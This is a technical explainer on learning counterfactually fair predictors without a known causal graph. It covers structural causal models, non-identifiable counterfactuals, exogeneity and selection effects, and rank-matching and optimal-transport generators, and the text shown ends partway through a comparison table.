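# Learning counterfactually fair predictors without a known causal graph

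## What does counterfactual fairness ask of a predictor?

A predictor is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different demographic group, such as another race or sex. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed this standard with insurance pricing, lending, hiring and policing in mind. Companies and public agencies in these fields train predictors on past records. If those records reflect discrimination, the predictors will tend to repeat it.

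The simplest remedy is to withhold the group characteristic from the predictor, which is then called unaware. This often fails because other features stand in for the missing one. An address often reveals a person's race (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*), and word choice can reveal gender. Another remedy, demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, but it leaves open what would have happened to an individual applicant had they belonged to another group. Counterfactual fairness depends on the answer, and working it out takes a causal model.

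S is the sensitive attribute, the group characteristic that should not affect the prediction. X represents a person's other recorded features, Y the outcome of interest (such as a loan default), U unrecorded background factors, and Ŷ the prediction of Y.

### Structural causal models

Working out what someone's record would have looked like with a different S requires an account of how S shapes the record, usually a structural causal model. The model consists of the observed variables, the background factors U, and an equation for each observed variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and U. The background factors are exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes them, and they follow a probability distribution across the population. Anyone who knew a person's U could use the equations to compute all of that person's observed variables.

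A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to each variable it directly affects. A variable is a descendant of S if a chain of arrows leads from S to it. Modellers usually assume that the graph has no loops, so no variable is among its own causes.

An intervention represents someone outside the system forcing a variable to take a value, as an experimenter does in a randomised trial. The modeller replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

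### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual combines an intervention with evidence about a particular person, and calculating it takes three steps. As an example, we use the very small model X = S + U, where S is either 0 or 1, and a person with S = 0 and X = 0.5.

1. Abduction: work back from the record to the background factors. Since U = X − S, this person has U = 0.5.
2. Action: intervene on S. Here that means setting S = 1.
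3. Prediction: run the equations forward with the same U. X = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The person's counterfactual record, which changes S while holding U fixed, is S = 1, X = 1.5. Changing S but leaving X at 0.5 would describe a different person, because the equation then gives U = −0.5. Comparing the person with a real member of the other group whose X is also 0.5 has the same problem, because it holds X fixed and lets U vary.

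Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. Income X depends on nationality (S = 1 for locals, 0 for immigrants) through X = 0.5 + 0.2S + U. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2, and he would have earned 0.7 as an immigrant. If the predictor gives Bob a 0.2 probability of fraud, it should give the same probability to his immigrant counterpart with an income of 0.7. The counterfactual income depends on the equation, so a modeller who believed that nationality has no effect on income would leave it at 0.9.

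Often the record does not determine U exactly. Suppose X records only whether a person passed a test. People pass when U + 0.5S exceeds 1, and U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. A person with S = 0 who failed has a U between 0 and 1. Had S been 1, this person would have passed if U were above 0.5, which has probability one half. In such cases abduction gives a probability distribution over U, and the counterfactual is also a distribution.

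### The definition

Kusner and colleagues define a predictor Ŷ as counterfactually fair if, for any record X = x and S = s,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s}(U) = y \mid X = x, S = s) = P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s'}(U) = y \mid X = x, S = s)$$

for every y and every value s′ that S can take. The subscript S ← s′ marks an intervention that sets S to s′. To the right of the bar, both sides have the person's actual record, which is the evidence for abduction. Only the intervention differs. In words, given everything on file about this person, the prediction has the same distribution in the actual world and in the world where S had been different.

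*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) defines the counterfactual prediction of a predictor f(X, S) as f applied to the counterfactual features and the counterfactual S. For the person with S = 0 and X = 0.5, the predictor Ŷ = X gives 0.5 in the actual world and 1.5 in the counterfactual one, so it is unfair. The predictor Ŷ = X − S gives 0.5 in both, so it is fair even though it uses S directly.

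The definition requires the two predictions to have the same distribution, not to be equal with certainty. Kusner and colleagues considered the stricter requirement and rejected it, partly because it would needlessly rule out a predictor that adds fresh random noise in each world. For a predictor that computes its output from U without added noise, the two versions are equivalent.

Checking only the average effect of S across the population is a much weaker test. Loftus and colleagues describe a case where U is 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half, and the prediction equals S for people with U = 1 and 1 − S for people with U = 0. Half the population gets a positive prediction whether everyone's S is set to 1 or to 0. S therefore has no effect on average, even though changing it flips every person's prediction. Counterfactual fairness rules out this predictor, provided U can be determined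 from a person's record, which is necessary for the predictor to use it.

The definition does not require accuracy, so a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair, as Silva (2024) notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. The definition also does not specify how to choose S. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, calls this choice a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. Some statisticians object that race and sex cannot be causes because nobody can intervene on them. Kusner and colleagues answer that "setting S" is shorthand for a bundle of more specific interventions, some of which people do carry out, such as randomising the names on job applications. That seems a reasonable reply, though the modeller must still decide which bundle S stands for.

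### Why deleting the sensitive attribute can create unfairness

In the standard example, from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer wants to predict accident rates Y. Aggressive driving, U, which the insurer cannot see, makes people more likely to have accidents and to buy red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than others do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. So race S and aggression U both have arrows into car colour X, and only U has an arrow into Y.

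An insurer that deletes race and predicts accidents from car colour will charge that group more for a taste that has nothing to do with accidents. With race in the data, an ordinary regression would have sorted this out. Let X be a numerical score for the taste for red cars, and suppose

$$X = \alpha S + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U.$$

Regressing Y on X alone gives a positive slope when β and γ are positive, because X carries some information about U. X changes with S, so the prediction does too. Regressing Y on both X and S gives a coefficient of γ/β on X and −αγ/β on S. When we substitute the equation for X, the terms in S cancel and the prediction is exactly γU.

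For example, suppose all three coefficients are 1, half of drivers have S = 1, and U has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The regression on X alone is Ŷ = 0.8(X − 0.5). It predicts 0 for a driver with S = 0 and X = 0.5. If the same driver had S = 1, X would be 1.5 and the prediction would be 0.8, although the true Y is 0.5 in both cases. The regression on X and S is Ŷ = X − S, which correctly predicts 0.5 in both cases.

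Adding S does not always help. The cancellation works here because S has no influence on Y. Kusner and colleagues give examples in which S does influence Y. In one, Y is an arrest record and X is the neighbourhood where a person lives, which affects arrests because the police patrol some areas more heavily. If Y = γU + θX, a regression on X and S reproduces Y, which changes with S through X. In another, employers discriminate, so S affects Y directly, and a regression that fits better copies the discrimination more closely. Even a perfect predictor of Y would not be counterfactually fair in these cases, so the modeller has to find the part of Y that S does not cause and predict from that.

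### A sufficient condition

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of S.

The proof follows the three steps. Let W be a non-descendant of S. W's equation computes it from its direct causes, their equations compute them from theirs, and so on back until only background factors remain. Neither S nor any of its descendants appears along the way, since otherwise a chain of arrows would run from S to W. Now suppose we compute W twice for the same person, first with S set to s and then with S set to s′. The abduction step gives the same distribution of U both times, because the evidence is the same. The action step replaces only the equation for S, which the calculation of W never uses. The prediction step therefore gives W the same value in both worlds for any given U. The same holds for several non-descendants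 together, and so for any function of them.

Nothing in the model causes the background factors U, so they are not descendants of the protected attribute. Any predictor of the form Ŷ = g(U) is therefore counterfactually fair, and the modeller can choose the g that best predicts Y.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The fair regression in the car example uses X, a descendant of S, but is still fair because the coefficient on S cancels the effect of S through X. Kusner and colleagues note that such cancellation does not happen in general.

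Causes of S are not descendants of S, so the lemma lets a predictor use them. This can look odd when S is a person's race, because the mother's race is a cause of S and a predictor based on it would count as counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of S and suggest treating the mother's race as sensitive too. Silva later complained that readers had treated this suggestion as a rule. The definition permits leaving a cause of S unprotected, and there may sometimes be good reason to do so.

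### Three levels of causal knowledge

The lemma is hard to apply because most people's files contain few features that are unaffected by race and sex. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. Their example uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, where the aim is to predict first-year grades from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam, without bias by race or sex.

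Level 1 uses only observed features that are not descendants of S. The modeller needs to know only which features those are, not any equations or latent variables. As Silva insists, this differs from deleting S alone, because the modeller also deletes everything that S influences. In the car example, Level 1 would remove the colour of the car and leave the insurer with no features. It would also leave no features in the law-school case, because Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect both college grades and exam scores.

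At Level 2, the modeller posits a latent variable that S does not cause, specifies how it produces the observed features, and infers it for each person. In the law school example, this variable is "knowledge". College grades follow a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of knowledge, race and sex. Exam scores follow a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, whose rate depends on a similar sum, and first-year grades are also normal. Fitting the model gives the weights and a distribution over each student's knowledge given their record. In general, the modeller draws several values of the latent variable U per person from this distribution, trains the predictor on those values and any observed non-descendants of S, and averages over U when making a new prediction. The model assumes that knowledge is independent of race and sex. If that assumption is wrong, or if knowledge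 is the wrong factor, the fairness guarantee no longer holds.

Level 3 assumes that each feature is a function of its observed causes plus an error term, and treats the error term as the background factor. If X = S + U, the background factor is U = X − S. For the law students, Kusner and colleagues regress college grades on race and sex and keep the residual, which is the student's actual grade minus the predicted one. They do the same for the exam score, then predict first-year grades from the two residuals. This approach doesn't require naming a latent variable. Level 3 also uses the most information from the record, and the residual predictor was somewhat more accurate than the one based on knowledge.

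Level 3 relies on an assumption that is easy to overlook. Silva points out that writing X = S + U makes a claim about averages and also commits the modeller to a single error term that each person keeps in both worlds. Suppose each person instead has two error terms, one for S = 0 and one for S = 1, both normal with variance 1 and with correlation ρ. If ρ = 1, the person with S = 0 and X = 0.5 would again have had X = 1.5. If ρ = 0, their counterfactual X has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Neither the observed data nor an experiment that assigned S at random could distinguish these cases, because nobody ever sees the same person in both worlds. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this in the original proposal, where they describe the untestable parts of a causal model as "conjectures formulated according to the best of our knowledge".

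### The missing graph

Every level relies on at least part of the causal graph. At Level 1 the modeller must know which features S influences. At Levels 2 and 3 the modeller must also know the causes of each feature and have some idea of the form of the equations. In practice people may agree on a few arrows (for example, that income does not affect birthplace) and have no firm view on the rest. Valério and colleagues put the number of possible graphs for ten variables at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸.

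Data can narrow down the causal graph but usually cannot determine it fully. If S and X are associated in the data, then without further assumptions an arrow from S to X fits as well as an arrow from X to S. Algorithms that search data for a causal graph therefore tend to leave some edges undirected, and Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, observe that some features in such a graph are only possible descendants of S. They also found that if the modeller knows that nothing else in the graph causes S, which is plausible for sex or race, and assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias, counterfactual fairness can be achieved as if the whole graph were known. The modeller can then tell which features descend from S. In the law-school case, the modellers already had an answer to that question, and it left them with no features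 to use. To use the information in grades and exam scores, they had to write down equations and estimate U.

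## Can counterfactuals be worked out from data when the causal graph is unknown?

Data alone cannot determine a person's counterfactuals. Even causal models that share a graph and fit the same data perfectly can disagree about what a person's features would have been had their protected attribute been different. Some assumptions narrow the choice of model, and a few of them supply some of the information the graph would have provided.

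### What goes wrong with the wrong graph

*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* illustrates the danger with a model of salaries. Race S affects education X₁, education affects salary Y, and salary affects the kind of car a person buys, X₂, which we can treat as a number:

$$X_1 = S + U + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2.$$

U is an unobserved factor, such as where the person lives, and each ε is random noise with variance 1. The predictor is a weighted sum, Ŷ = W₁X₁ + W₂X₂ + W_S S. Changing a person's S from 0 to 1 raises X₁ by 1, which raises Y by 1, which raises X₂ by 1, so the prediction changes by |W₁ + W₂ + W_S|. This is the predictor's total effect, the average absolute difference between a person's prediction and the prediction for their counterfactual. A counterfactually fair predictor has a total effect of zero.

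If the modeller gets the last arrow backwards and believes that the car affects the salary, no chain of arrows in the modeller's graph leads from race to the car. The counterfactual record therefore keeps the old car, and the modeller computes a total effect of |W₁ + W_S|. For a predictor that uses only the car, with W₂ = 1 and the other weights at zero, the modeller computes a total effect of 0 when it is actually 1.

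The mistake also affects training. Suppose half the people have S = 1. With no fairness constraint, least squares gives education and car a weight of 0.5 each, and the true total effect is 1. If the modeller then looks for the most accurate predictor whose computed total effect is zero, the result is 0.44(X₁ − S) + 0.56X₂ plus a constant. The weight on the car rises because the car is the only way left for information about race to enter the prediction. The modeller believes this predictor has a total effect of zero, but its true total effect is 0.56.

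Missing an arrow causes a similar error. In another version of the example, only 10 per cent of people have S = 1, and the modeller overlooks the arrow from race to education. Only S then changes in the computed counterfactual, so the computed total effect is |W_S|. Every predictor that leaves out race therefore has a computed effect of zero and passes the check, including Ŷ = X₁, whose true total effect is 1.

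### Why causal discovery does not solve the problem

The data do contain evidence against the reversed arrow. If race had no influence on the car, and nothing influenced race, the two would be independent, but the average X₂ differs by 1 between the groups. Causal discovery algorithms use this kind of evidence, checking which variables are independent and which become independent when others are held fixed. In the salary example, the results of these checks, together with the knowledge that nothing causes S, are enough to orient every arrow.

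Independences in the data are often not enough to determine the causal graph. If the sensitive attribute S affects two features and one of those features also affects the other, all three variables are associated, and no independence remains to show which feature affects the other.

Small groups also make arrows harder to detect. In the example with the 10 per cent minority, if U has variance 1, the difference in education between the groups is about four standard errors with 400 records, and an algorithm would be unlikely to miss it. If race had a tenth of that effect, it would take 40,000 records to make the difference equally clear. Algorithms are therefore most likely to miss weak arrows that concern small minorities.

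Many of the algorithms also assume that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones. They usually assume faithfulness too, which means that if two variables are independent, it is because of the graph's structure and not because effects cancelled out. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, mention the objection that some effects exist to balance others, for instance in policy. A bursary that exactly offset one group's lower family income would hide the effect of S on students' budgets.

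### Two models with the same data

Suppose the modeller has the right graph and unlimited data. The graph could hardly be simpler: S and U both affect X, and nothing else does. U is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) in both groups. Here are two possible equations for X:

- the shift model, X = S + U;
- the mirror model, X = S + (1 − 2S)U.

The factor 1 − 2S is 1 when S = 0 and −1 when S = 1, so in the mirror model U raises X in one group and lowers it in the other. For example, X could be a performance rating and U assertiveness, with managers rewarding assertiveness in men and punishing it in women. The normal distribution is symmetric, so 1 + U and 1 − U have the same distribution, and both models produce the same data in each group.

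| | Shift model | Mirror model |
|---|---|---|
| X when S = 0 | U | U |
| X when S = 1 | 1 + U | 1 − U |
| Distribution of X when S = 1 | normal, mean 1, variance 1 | normal, mean 1, variance 1 |
| Counterfactual X for a person with S = 0, X = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| That person's X − S, actual and counterfactual | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| That person's (1 − 2S)(X − S), actual and counterfactual | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

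The predictor Ŷ = X − S is exactly fair under the shift model. Under the mirror model it is unfair by 1 for this person and by about 1.6 on average. The predictor (1 − 2S)(X − S) is fair under the mirror model but not under the shift model. A modeller has to choose between them, and no amount of data can show which is fair. Averaging over several candidate graphs, as some methods do, would not help either, because both models have the same graph.

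An experiment would not help, because setting everyone's S to 1 produces the same distribution of X under both models. Loftus and colleagues note that statisticians have traditionally avoided this problem by estimating only quantities that depend on one world at a time, such as average effects. That approach doesn't work for fairness to an individual, which requires comparing the same person in two worlds.

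In the earlier example, where each person has two error terms with correlation ρ, the shift model corresponds to ρ = 1 and the mirror model to ρ = −1. For values in between, this person's average counterfactual is 1 + 0.5ρ, so the data are consistent with any average from 0.5 to 1.5. A modeller can report such a range instead of a single value, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does for measures of counterfactual fairness. The range is likely to be wider when the modeller makes fewer assumptions.

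The same difficulty appears in much of the literature. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example in which a feature equals U in one group and either U − 1 or −U in the other, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Both versions produce the same distribution of data, but someone in the second group with a value of −0.2 has a counterfactual of 0.8 under U − 1 and 0.2 under −U. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) shows more generally that if S affects the outcome through other features, observational data and the graph are not enough to compute the quantities behind counterfactual fairness, even when there are no hidden common causes. The result assumes nothing about the form of the equations, so further assumptions could still help.

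The mirror model also shows why independence from S is a poor test of fairness. The term (1 − 2S)U is standard normal in both groups, so it is statistically independent of S, yet changing S flips its sign for every person. An auditor who found that a score had the same distribution in both groups would still not know whether S influences each person's score. Kusner and colleagues raise this objection to the variational fair autoencoder, an earlier method that infers a latent factor and penalises differences in it between groups. They say such a penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

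Any method that learns to generate counterfactuals from data can reproduce the observed data and still differ arbitrarily from the true process. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), which uses a neural network to generate counterfactual patients, acknowledges this limitation. A predictor that looks fair when tested on the generated counterfactuals may therefore be unfair under the true process.

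### What exogeneity settles

The most common assumption is that S is exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes it and no hidden factor influences both S and the features. The background factors then have the same distribution in every group. So if everyone with S = 0 had instead had S = 1, their features would have had the same distribution as those of the people who actually have S = 1. Statisticians call this ignorability. A randomised trial guarantees it, because chance decides who gets the treatment.

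Exogeneity doesn't determine which person in one group corresponds to which person in the other. Suppose the group with S = 0 consists of three people with test scores of 40, 50 and 60, and the group with S = 1 consists of three people with scores of 55, 60 and 80. Under exogeneity, the first three people would have scored 55, 60 and 80 had their S been 1, an average gain of 15 points. But exogeneity allows all six ways of assigning these scores to the three people, so the person who scored 40 might have scored 55, 60 or 80.

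### Matching people by rank

A stronger assumption determines a single assignment. Suppose a single number U summarizes all the background factors behind a feature X, and a higher U means a higher X in every group. The counterfactual then follows in three steps.

1. U has the same distribution in both groups, so a person whose U is at the 69th percentile of their own group would be at the 69th percentile of the other group too.
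2. X rises with U, so this person's X is also at the 69th percentile of their own group.
3. Changing S leaves U alone, so the counterfactual X is at the 69th percentile of the other group.

In the three-person example, 40 becomes 55, 50 becomes 60 and 60 becomes 80. In general, let F_s(x) be the fraction of group s whose feature is at or below x. The counterfactual of x is the value at the same rank in group s′:

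$$x' = F_{s'}^{-1}\big(F_s(x)\big).$$

For the person with S = 0 and X = 0.5, F₀(0.5) is 0.69, and the value at that rank in a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 is 1.5, which matches the shift model's answer. The modeller can do this calculation without an equation for X because it uses only the two groups' distributions, which the modeller can estimate from the data.

The formula fails if U raises X in one group and lowers it in the other. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, prove that if the relationship between U and X is smooth and strictly monotone within each group, only two candidates remain: the value at the same rank and the value at the mirrored rank,

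$$x' = F_{s'}^{-1}\big(F_s(x)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad x' = F_{s'}^{-1}\big(1 - F_s(x)\big).$$

The same person's mirrored rank is 0.31, which gives the mirror model's answer of 0.5. The method trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals, and according to the paper, the network's starting values and the optimiser determine which of the two models it learns. The proof allows for other features that S does not influence. If there are any, the modeller computes ranks among people who share those features.

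Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, prove that exogeneity and monotonicity together make the counterfactual identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine it uniquely. Their proof assumes that the direction of monotonicity is the same in every group. It can be up or down, because replacing U with −U turns one into the other. Several familiar models build in this requirement, including the additive model X = f(S) + U, which Kusner and colleagues use at Level 3, and the model X = l(S) + s(S)U, which lets the spread differ between groups but requires the scale s(S) to be positive. The mirror model is the second model with a scale of −1 for the group with S = 1.

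The assumption of a common direction is often plausible. More knowledge should raise an exam score whatever the student's race, and the assertiveness example is more of a special case. The assumption of a single U is harder to defend. Suppose a score equals knowledge plus the benefit of tutoring for one group, but knowledge plus half that benefit for the other. Two people in the first group with the same score, one well tutored and the other knowledgeable, would have different scores if they were in the second. No single number could then determine a person's rank in both groups, and this problem could not be detected from the data. The method also needs a feature from which U can be recovered exactly, which is not possible with a pass/fail record.

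Ma and colleagues show that the average distance between the two candidates, and so the average error from choosing the wrong one, is at most twice the standard deviation of the feature in the other group. They call the difference negligible when that standard deviation is small. In the example the average distance is 1.6 and the bound is 2. But a feature that barely varies within a group gives the predictor little information about individuals. The features that matter most for prediction usually vary a great deal within groups, and for those the two candidates can be far apart. In Ma and colleagues' fully synthetic dataset, where they could check counterfactuals against the truth, the noise in the affected feature had a variance of only 0.01, so the candidates were almost the same.

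### Several features at once

With several features, there are infinitely many candidates instead of two. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove this with a rotation. Suppose two background factors, U₁ and U₂, are independent and standard normal. Plotted for many people, they form a round cloud centred on zero, which keeps its shape when rotated by any angle. Any model of how the factors produce the features can be altered to rotate the factors first for people with S = 1. The altered model produces the same data but, in general, different counterfactuals.

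For example, let X₁ = S + U₁ and X₂ = S + U₂ be scores on two tests, and take a person with S = 0, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0. Without rotation, the person's counterfactual scores for S = 1 are 2 and 1. With a quarter turn they are 1 and 2, and with a half turn 0 and 1. Each point on the circle of radius 1 around (1, 1) is the counterfactual for some rotation angle. The result holds even with infinite data, a known graph and no hidden common causes, provided the model treats the features as a block with several background factors.

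Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested whether a neural network could work out counterfactuals about points on ellipses. Each ellipse has two unobserved parameters, and an angle picks out a point on it. Given one point, the network had to draw the rest of the ellipse by predicting where that point would have been at other angles. When the angle was independent of the ellipse's shape, as in a randomised trial, the average error was 607 per cent.

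Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also propose a way to measure how wrong the counterfactuals could be. The modeller trains one generator as usual, then trains a second to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first as much as possible about counterfactuals. In a test with one background factor and a known functional form, the second generator's fit got worse as soon as it started to disagree, as expected if only one answer is possible. In a test with two factors, it could disagree a great deal before its fit got worse. Its squared disagreement reached about the average squared change caused by the intervention, so the counterfactuals could be about as wrong as if the modeller had left the records unchanged. Training may not find the largest possible disagreement, so a small measured disagreement is weaker evidence than a large one.

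If each feature has its own single background factor, independent of the others, the modeller can apply the ranking argument to one feature at a time, among people with the same values of that feature's causes. But this requires the causal graph, or at least an order in which the features arise. For example, suppose two features are independent standard normal variables in the group with S = 0, and have the same means and variances but a correlation of 0.6 in the group with S = 1. A person with S = 0 has X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0. Their counterfactual under S = 1 is X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.6 if X₁ comes first, but X₁ = 0.8 and X₂ = 0 if X₂ comes first. Both orders fit the data, and causal discovery from independences cannot tell them apart here.

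The other option is to restrict the equations. According to *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), which draws on results by Judea Pearl, counterfactuals in linear models are identifiable whenever the model's parameters are. If S is exogenous and all the equations are linear, changing S shifts each feature by the same amount for everyone. That amount is the difference between the group averages, so the modeller can find it without knowing how the features affect one another. Linearity rules out the mirror model, which multiplies S by U. It also implies that the groups' distributions have the same shape and differ only in position, which the modeller can check. The linear model is wrong if the shapes differ, but it may also be wrong if they match, since the mirror model passes the same check.

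Even Ma and colleagues, who do without most of the graph, need to know which features S may influence. They argue that a method that ignores this distinction cannot identify counterfactuals. A modeller who is unsure about a feature can treat it as influenced by S, though Ma and colleagues describe this as a heuristic without a guarantee. This default is sensible for a feature that is independent of S, because such a feature has the same distribution in both groups and matching by rank leaves it unchanged. The opposite mistake, treating an influenced feature as fixed, caused the error with the car in the salary example.

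### Hidden common causes

Everything so far assumes that S is exogenous. Suppose instead that a hidden factor, such as family wealth at birth, is correlated with both S and the features. Let X = S + U again, but with U averaging 0 in the group with S = 0 and 1 in the group with S = 1. The group averages of X are then 0 and 2, although S adds only 1. For a person with S = 0 and X = 0.5, the true counterfactual is 1.5, but matching by rank gives 2.5. A predictor built to treat 0.5 and 2.5 alike would correct for wealth as well as for S.

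This is a real concern for race. Fawkes and colleagues point out that in many Western countries a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, income and neighbourhood, so a comparison with a randomised trial is far-fetched. Treating the parents' race as sensitive too would not remove the problem, because it is correlated with the same circumstances one generation earlier. Whether a counterfactual should correct for these circumstances depends on what we take race to be. Many social scientists see differences in resources and opportunity as part of what race is, and on that view it is unclear what changing race alone would mean.

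If the modeller has recorded the common causes, they can match people by rank within groups that share the same values of those causes, for example among people from equally wealthy families. Ma and colleagues assume that the common causes are recorded. The matching requires every such group to include people with each value of S, and it fails if a common cause is missing from the records.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove two further results for cases with hidden common causes, but neither fits the fairness setting well. One uses an instrument, a variable that affects the feature only through S and is independent of U. The instrument must take at least as many values as S and influence S strongly. In their application, simulating video streaming, the instrument was the randomly chosen algorithm that set the video quality. It is hard to think of anything comparable that changes a person's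 race without otherwise affecting their life. The other result uses recorded variables that account for all the dependence between the cause and U, and it works for several features at once. In the ellipse experiment this approach cut the error to about 1 per cent. The recorded variable there also shifted the distribution of U, which makes a rotation of the factors detectable. But the proof takes derivatives with respect to the cause, so it applies to a continuous attribute such as age but not to an S with only two values.

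### Selection into the data

Even if S is random at birth, it may not be exogenous in the dataset. Most datasets cover only some of the population, such as people who applied, were arrested or took out a loan. If S and the features both affect who is included, S will usually be associated with the background factors within the dataset.

Suppose X = S + U in the general population, with U standard normal in both groups, and only people with X above 1 apply to law school. People with S = 0 need a U above 1 to apply, while people with S = 1 need only a U above 0, so the applicants with S = 0 are a more select group. An applicant with S = 0 and X = 1.5 has a true counterfactual of 2.5. But this person ranks only slightly above the median of the applicants with S = 0, and the same rank among the applicants with S = 1 gives 1.8. The method treats a very strong candidate as a fairly ordinary one.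 Fawkes and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a disability that halves the time they can study. Someone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, but a model that assumes exogeneity would take their counterfactual to be an average applicant without the disability.

In the law-school data, a model that treats sex (S) as exogenous is correct only if every man who applied would, had he been born female, still have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and applied, with grades like those of the women who did apply. Fawkes and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the same data from the 1950s, when many of these men would not have gone to college had they been women.

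They also show that, when sex is exogenous in the general population, a model with an exogenous S and independent background factors can produce the correct counterfactuals in the selected data only if selection meets a fairness condition. For each person, the chance of being in the data had they been male, divided by the overall inclusion rate for men, must equal the chance had they been female, divided by the overall rate for women.

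This condition can be tested. Suppose women overall are half as likely as men to appear in the data. The condition then implies that no woman, whatever her features, has more than a one-half chance of appearing, because her chance as a man would otherwise exceed 1. Fawkes and colleagues apply this test to Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, which Ma and colleagues also use with gender as the sensitive attribute. The limit for women in Adult is about 0.48. But the dataset includes everyone in a census file who met certain criteria, such as working a positive number of hours, so a woman who met them was certain to be included. No model of this type can therefore give the correct counterfactuals for sex in Adult.

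The corresponding limits are 0.75 for the law-school data and 0.42 for German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. Nobody knows the inclusion probabilities well enough to say whether any woman's exceeds the limit, and Fawkes and colleagues warn that passing the test is not good evidence that the model is right. They say a modeller who assumes exogeneity should be able to argue that the data cover the whole population, that S and the features do not both affect who is included, or that the effects of selection happen to cancel out. A census would meet the first condition and a random sample the second. If none of these conditions holds, the data no longer determine even how a group as a whole would have looked with a different S, and the modeller needs information about the people missing from the dataset.

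## How are counterfactual records generated without a causal graph?

A generator takes a person's record and returns an estimate of what the record would have been with a different value of S. This requires a rule that pairs positions in one group with positions in the other. The data do not determine this rule, so each method gets it from another source, such as an assumption about ranks, a preference for small changes, or the way a neural network happens to train. Nearly all the methods also assume that S is exogenous.

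### Matching ranks

The rank formula in the previous section needs only the two groups' distributions, so a modeller can apply it directly to the records. Suppose six people with S = 0 scored 40, 44, 50, 54, 60 and 64 on a test, and three people with S = 1 scored 55, 60 and 80. Half of the first group scored 50 or less. In the second group, 60 is the lowest score with at least half the group at or below it, so the person who scored 50 gets a counterfactual score of 60.

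The people who scored 50 and 54 in the first group both get a counterfactual score of 60. Mapping 60 back to the first group gives 54, so the person who scored 50 does not get their original score back. Interpolating between scores helps, but the estimate stays rough when one group is small, and near the top and bottom of any group.

*On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses ranks to replace the training data instead of adding to it. Its marginal mapping gives each person the average, over all groups, of the values at that person's rank, weighted by group size. In the earlier example with three people in each group, the two people at the lowest rank (40 and 55) get 47.5, the middle two (50 and 60) get 55, and the top two (60 and 80) get 70. Any predictor trained on these values alone treats a person and their rank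 counterpart alike.

Orthogonalisation, a simpler alternative, subtracts the group's average from each score and adds back the overall average. The first group's scores become 47.5, 57.5 and 67.5, and the second group's become 47.5, 52.5 and 72.5. This works if S adds the same amount to everyone's score. That cannot be true here because the two groups' scores are spaced differently, and the middle person in each group ends up 5 points from the other.

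The same preprocessing can test whether past decisions were counterfactually fair. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the conditions each mapping requires, decisions are counterfactually fair exactly when they are independent of S among people with the same processed features. They reason that the same processed features give the same evidence about a person's background factors, whatever that person's S. An auditor could therefore predict past loan decisions from the processed features, then check whether adding S improves the prediction.

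The test can give the wrong result if the conditions fail. In the mirror model, X = S + (1 − 2S)U, orthogonalisation turns X into (1 − 2S)U, plus a constant. A lender who based decisions only on U would be fair, but two people from different groups with the same processed value would have opposite values of U, so the auditor would wrongly find discrimination.

### Several features and optimal transport

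Marginal mapping handles each feature separately, so it loses the relationships between features. In the earlier example, two features are correlated only in the group with S = 1, and each has the same distribution in both groups. Mapping them separately therefore changes nothing, and they have a correlation of 0 in the generated records. As a population, these records do not resemble the people who actually have S = 1.

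Optimal transport maps all the features together, using the pairing that reproduces the other group's joint distribution while changing people's features as little as possible, usually in terms of average squared distance. With a single feature, this is the same as matching ranks. For example, pairing 40, 50 and 60 with 55, 60 and 80 in order gives squared distances of 225, 100 and 400, a total of 725. Every other pairing gives a larger total, up to 1,725 for the reverse order.

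With two features, optimal transport gives a different counterfactual from other methods. The table shows the counterfactual for a person with S = 0, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0 in the correlation example.

| Method | Counterfactual X₁ and X₂ | Correlation in the generated records |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks, each feature separately | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Ranks, X₁ first, then X₂ given X₁ | 1 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ranks, X₂ first, then X₁ given X₂ | 0.8 and 0 | 0.6 |
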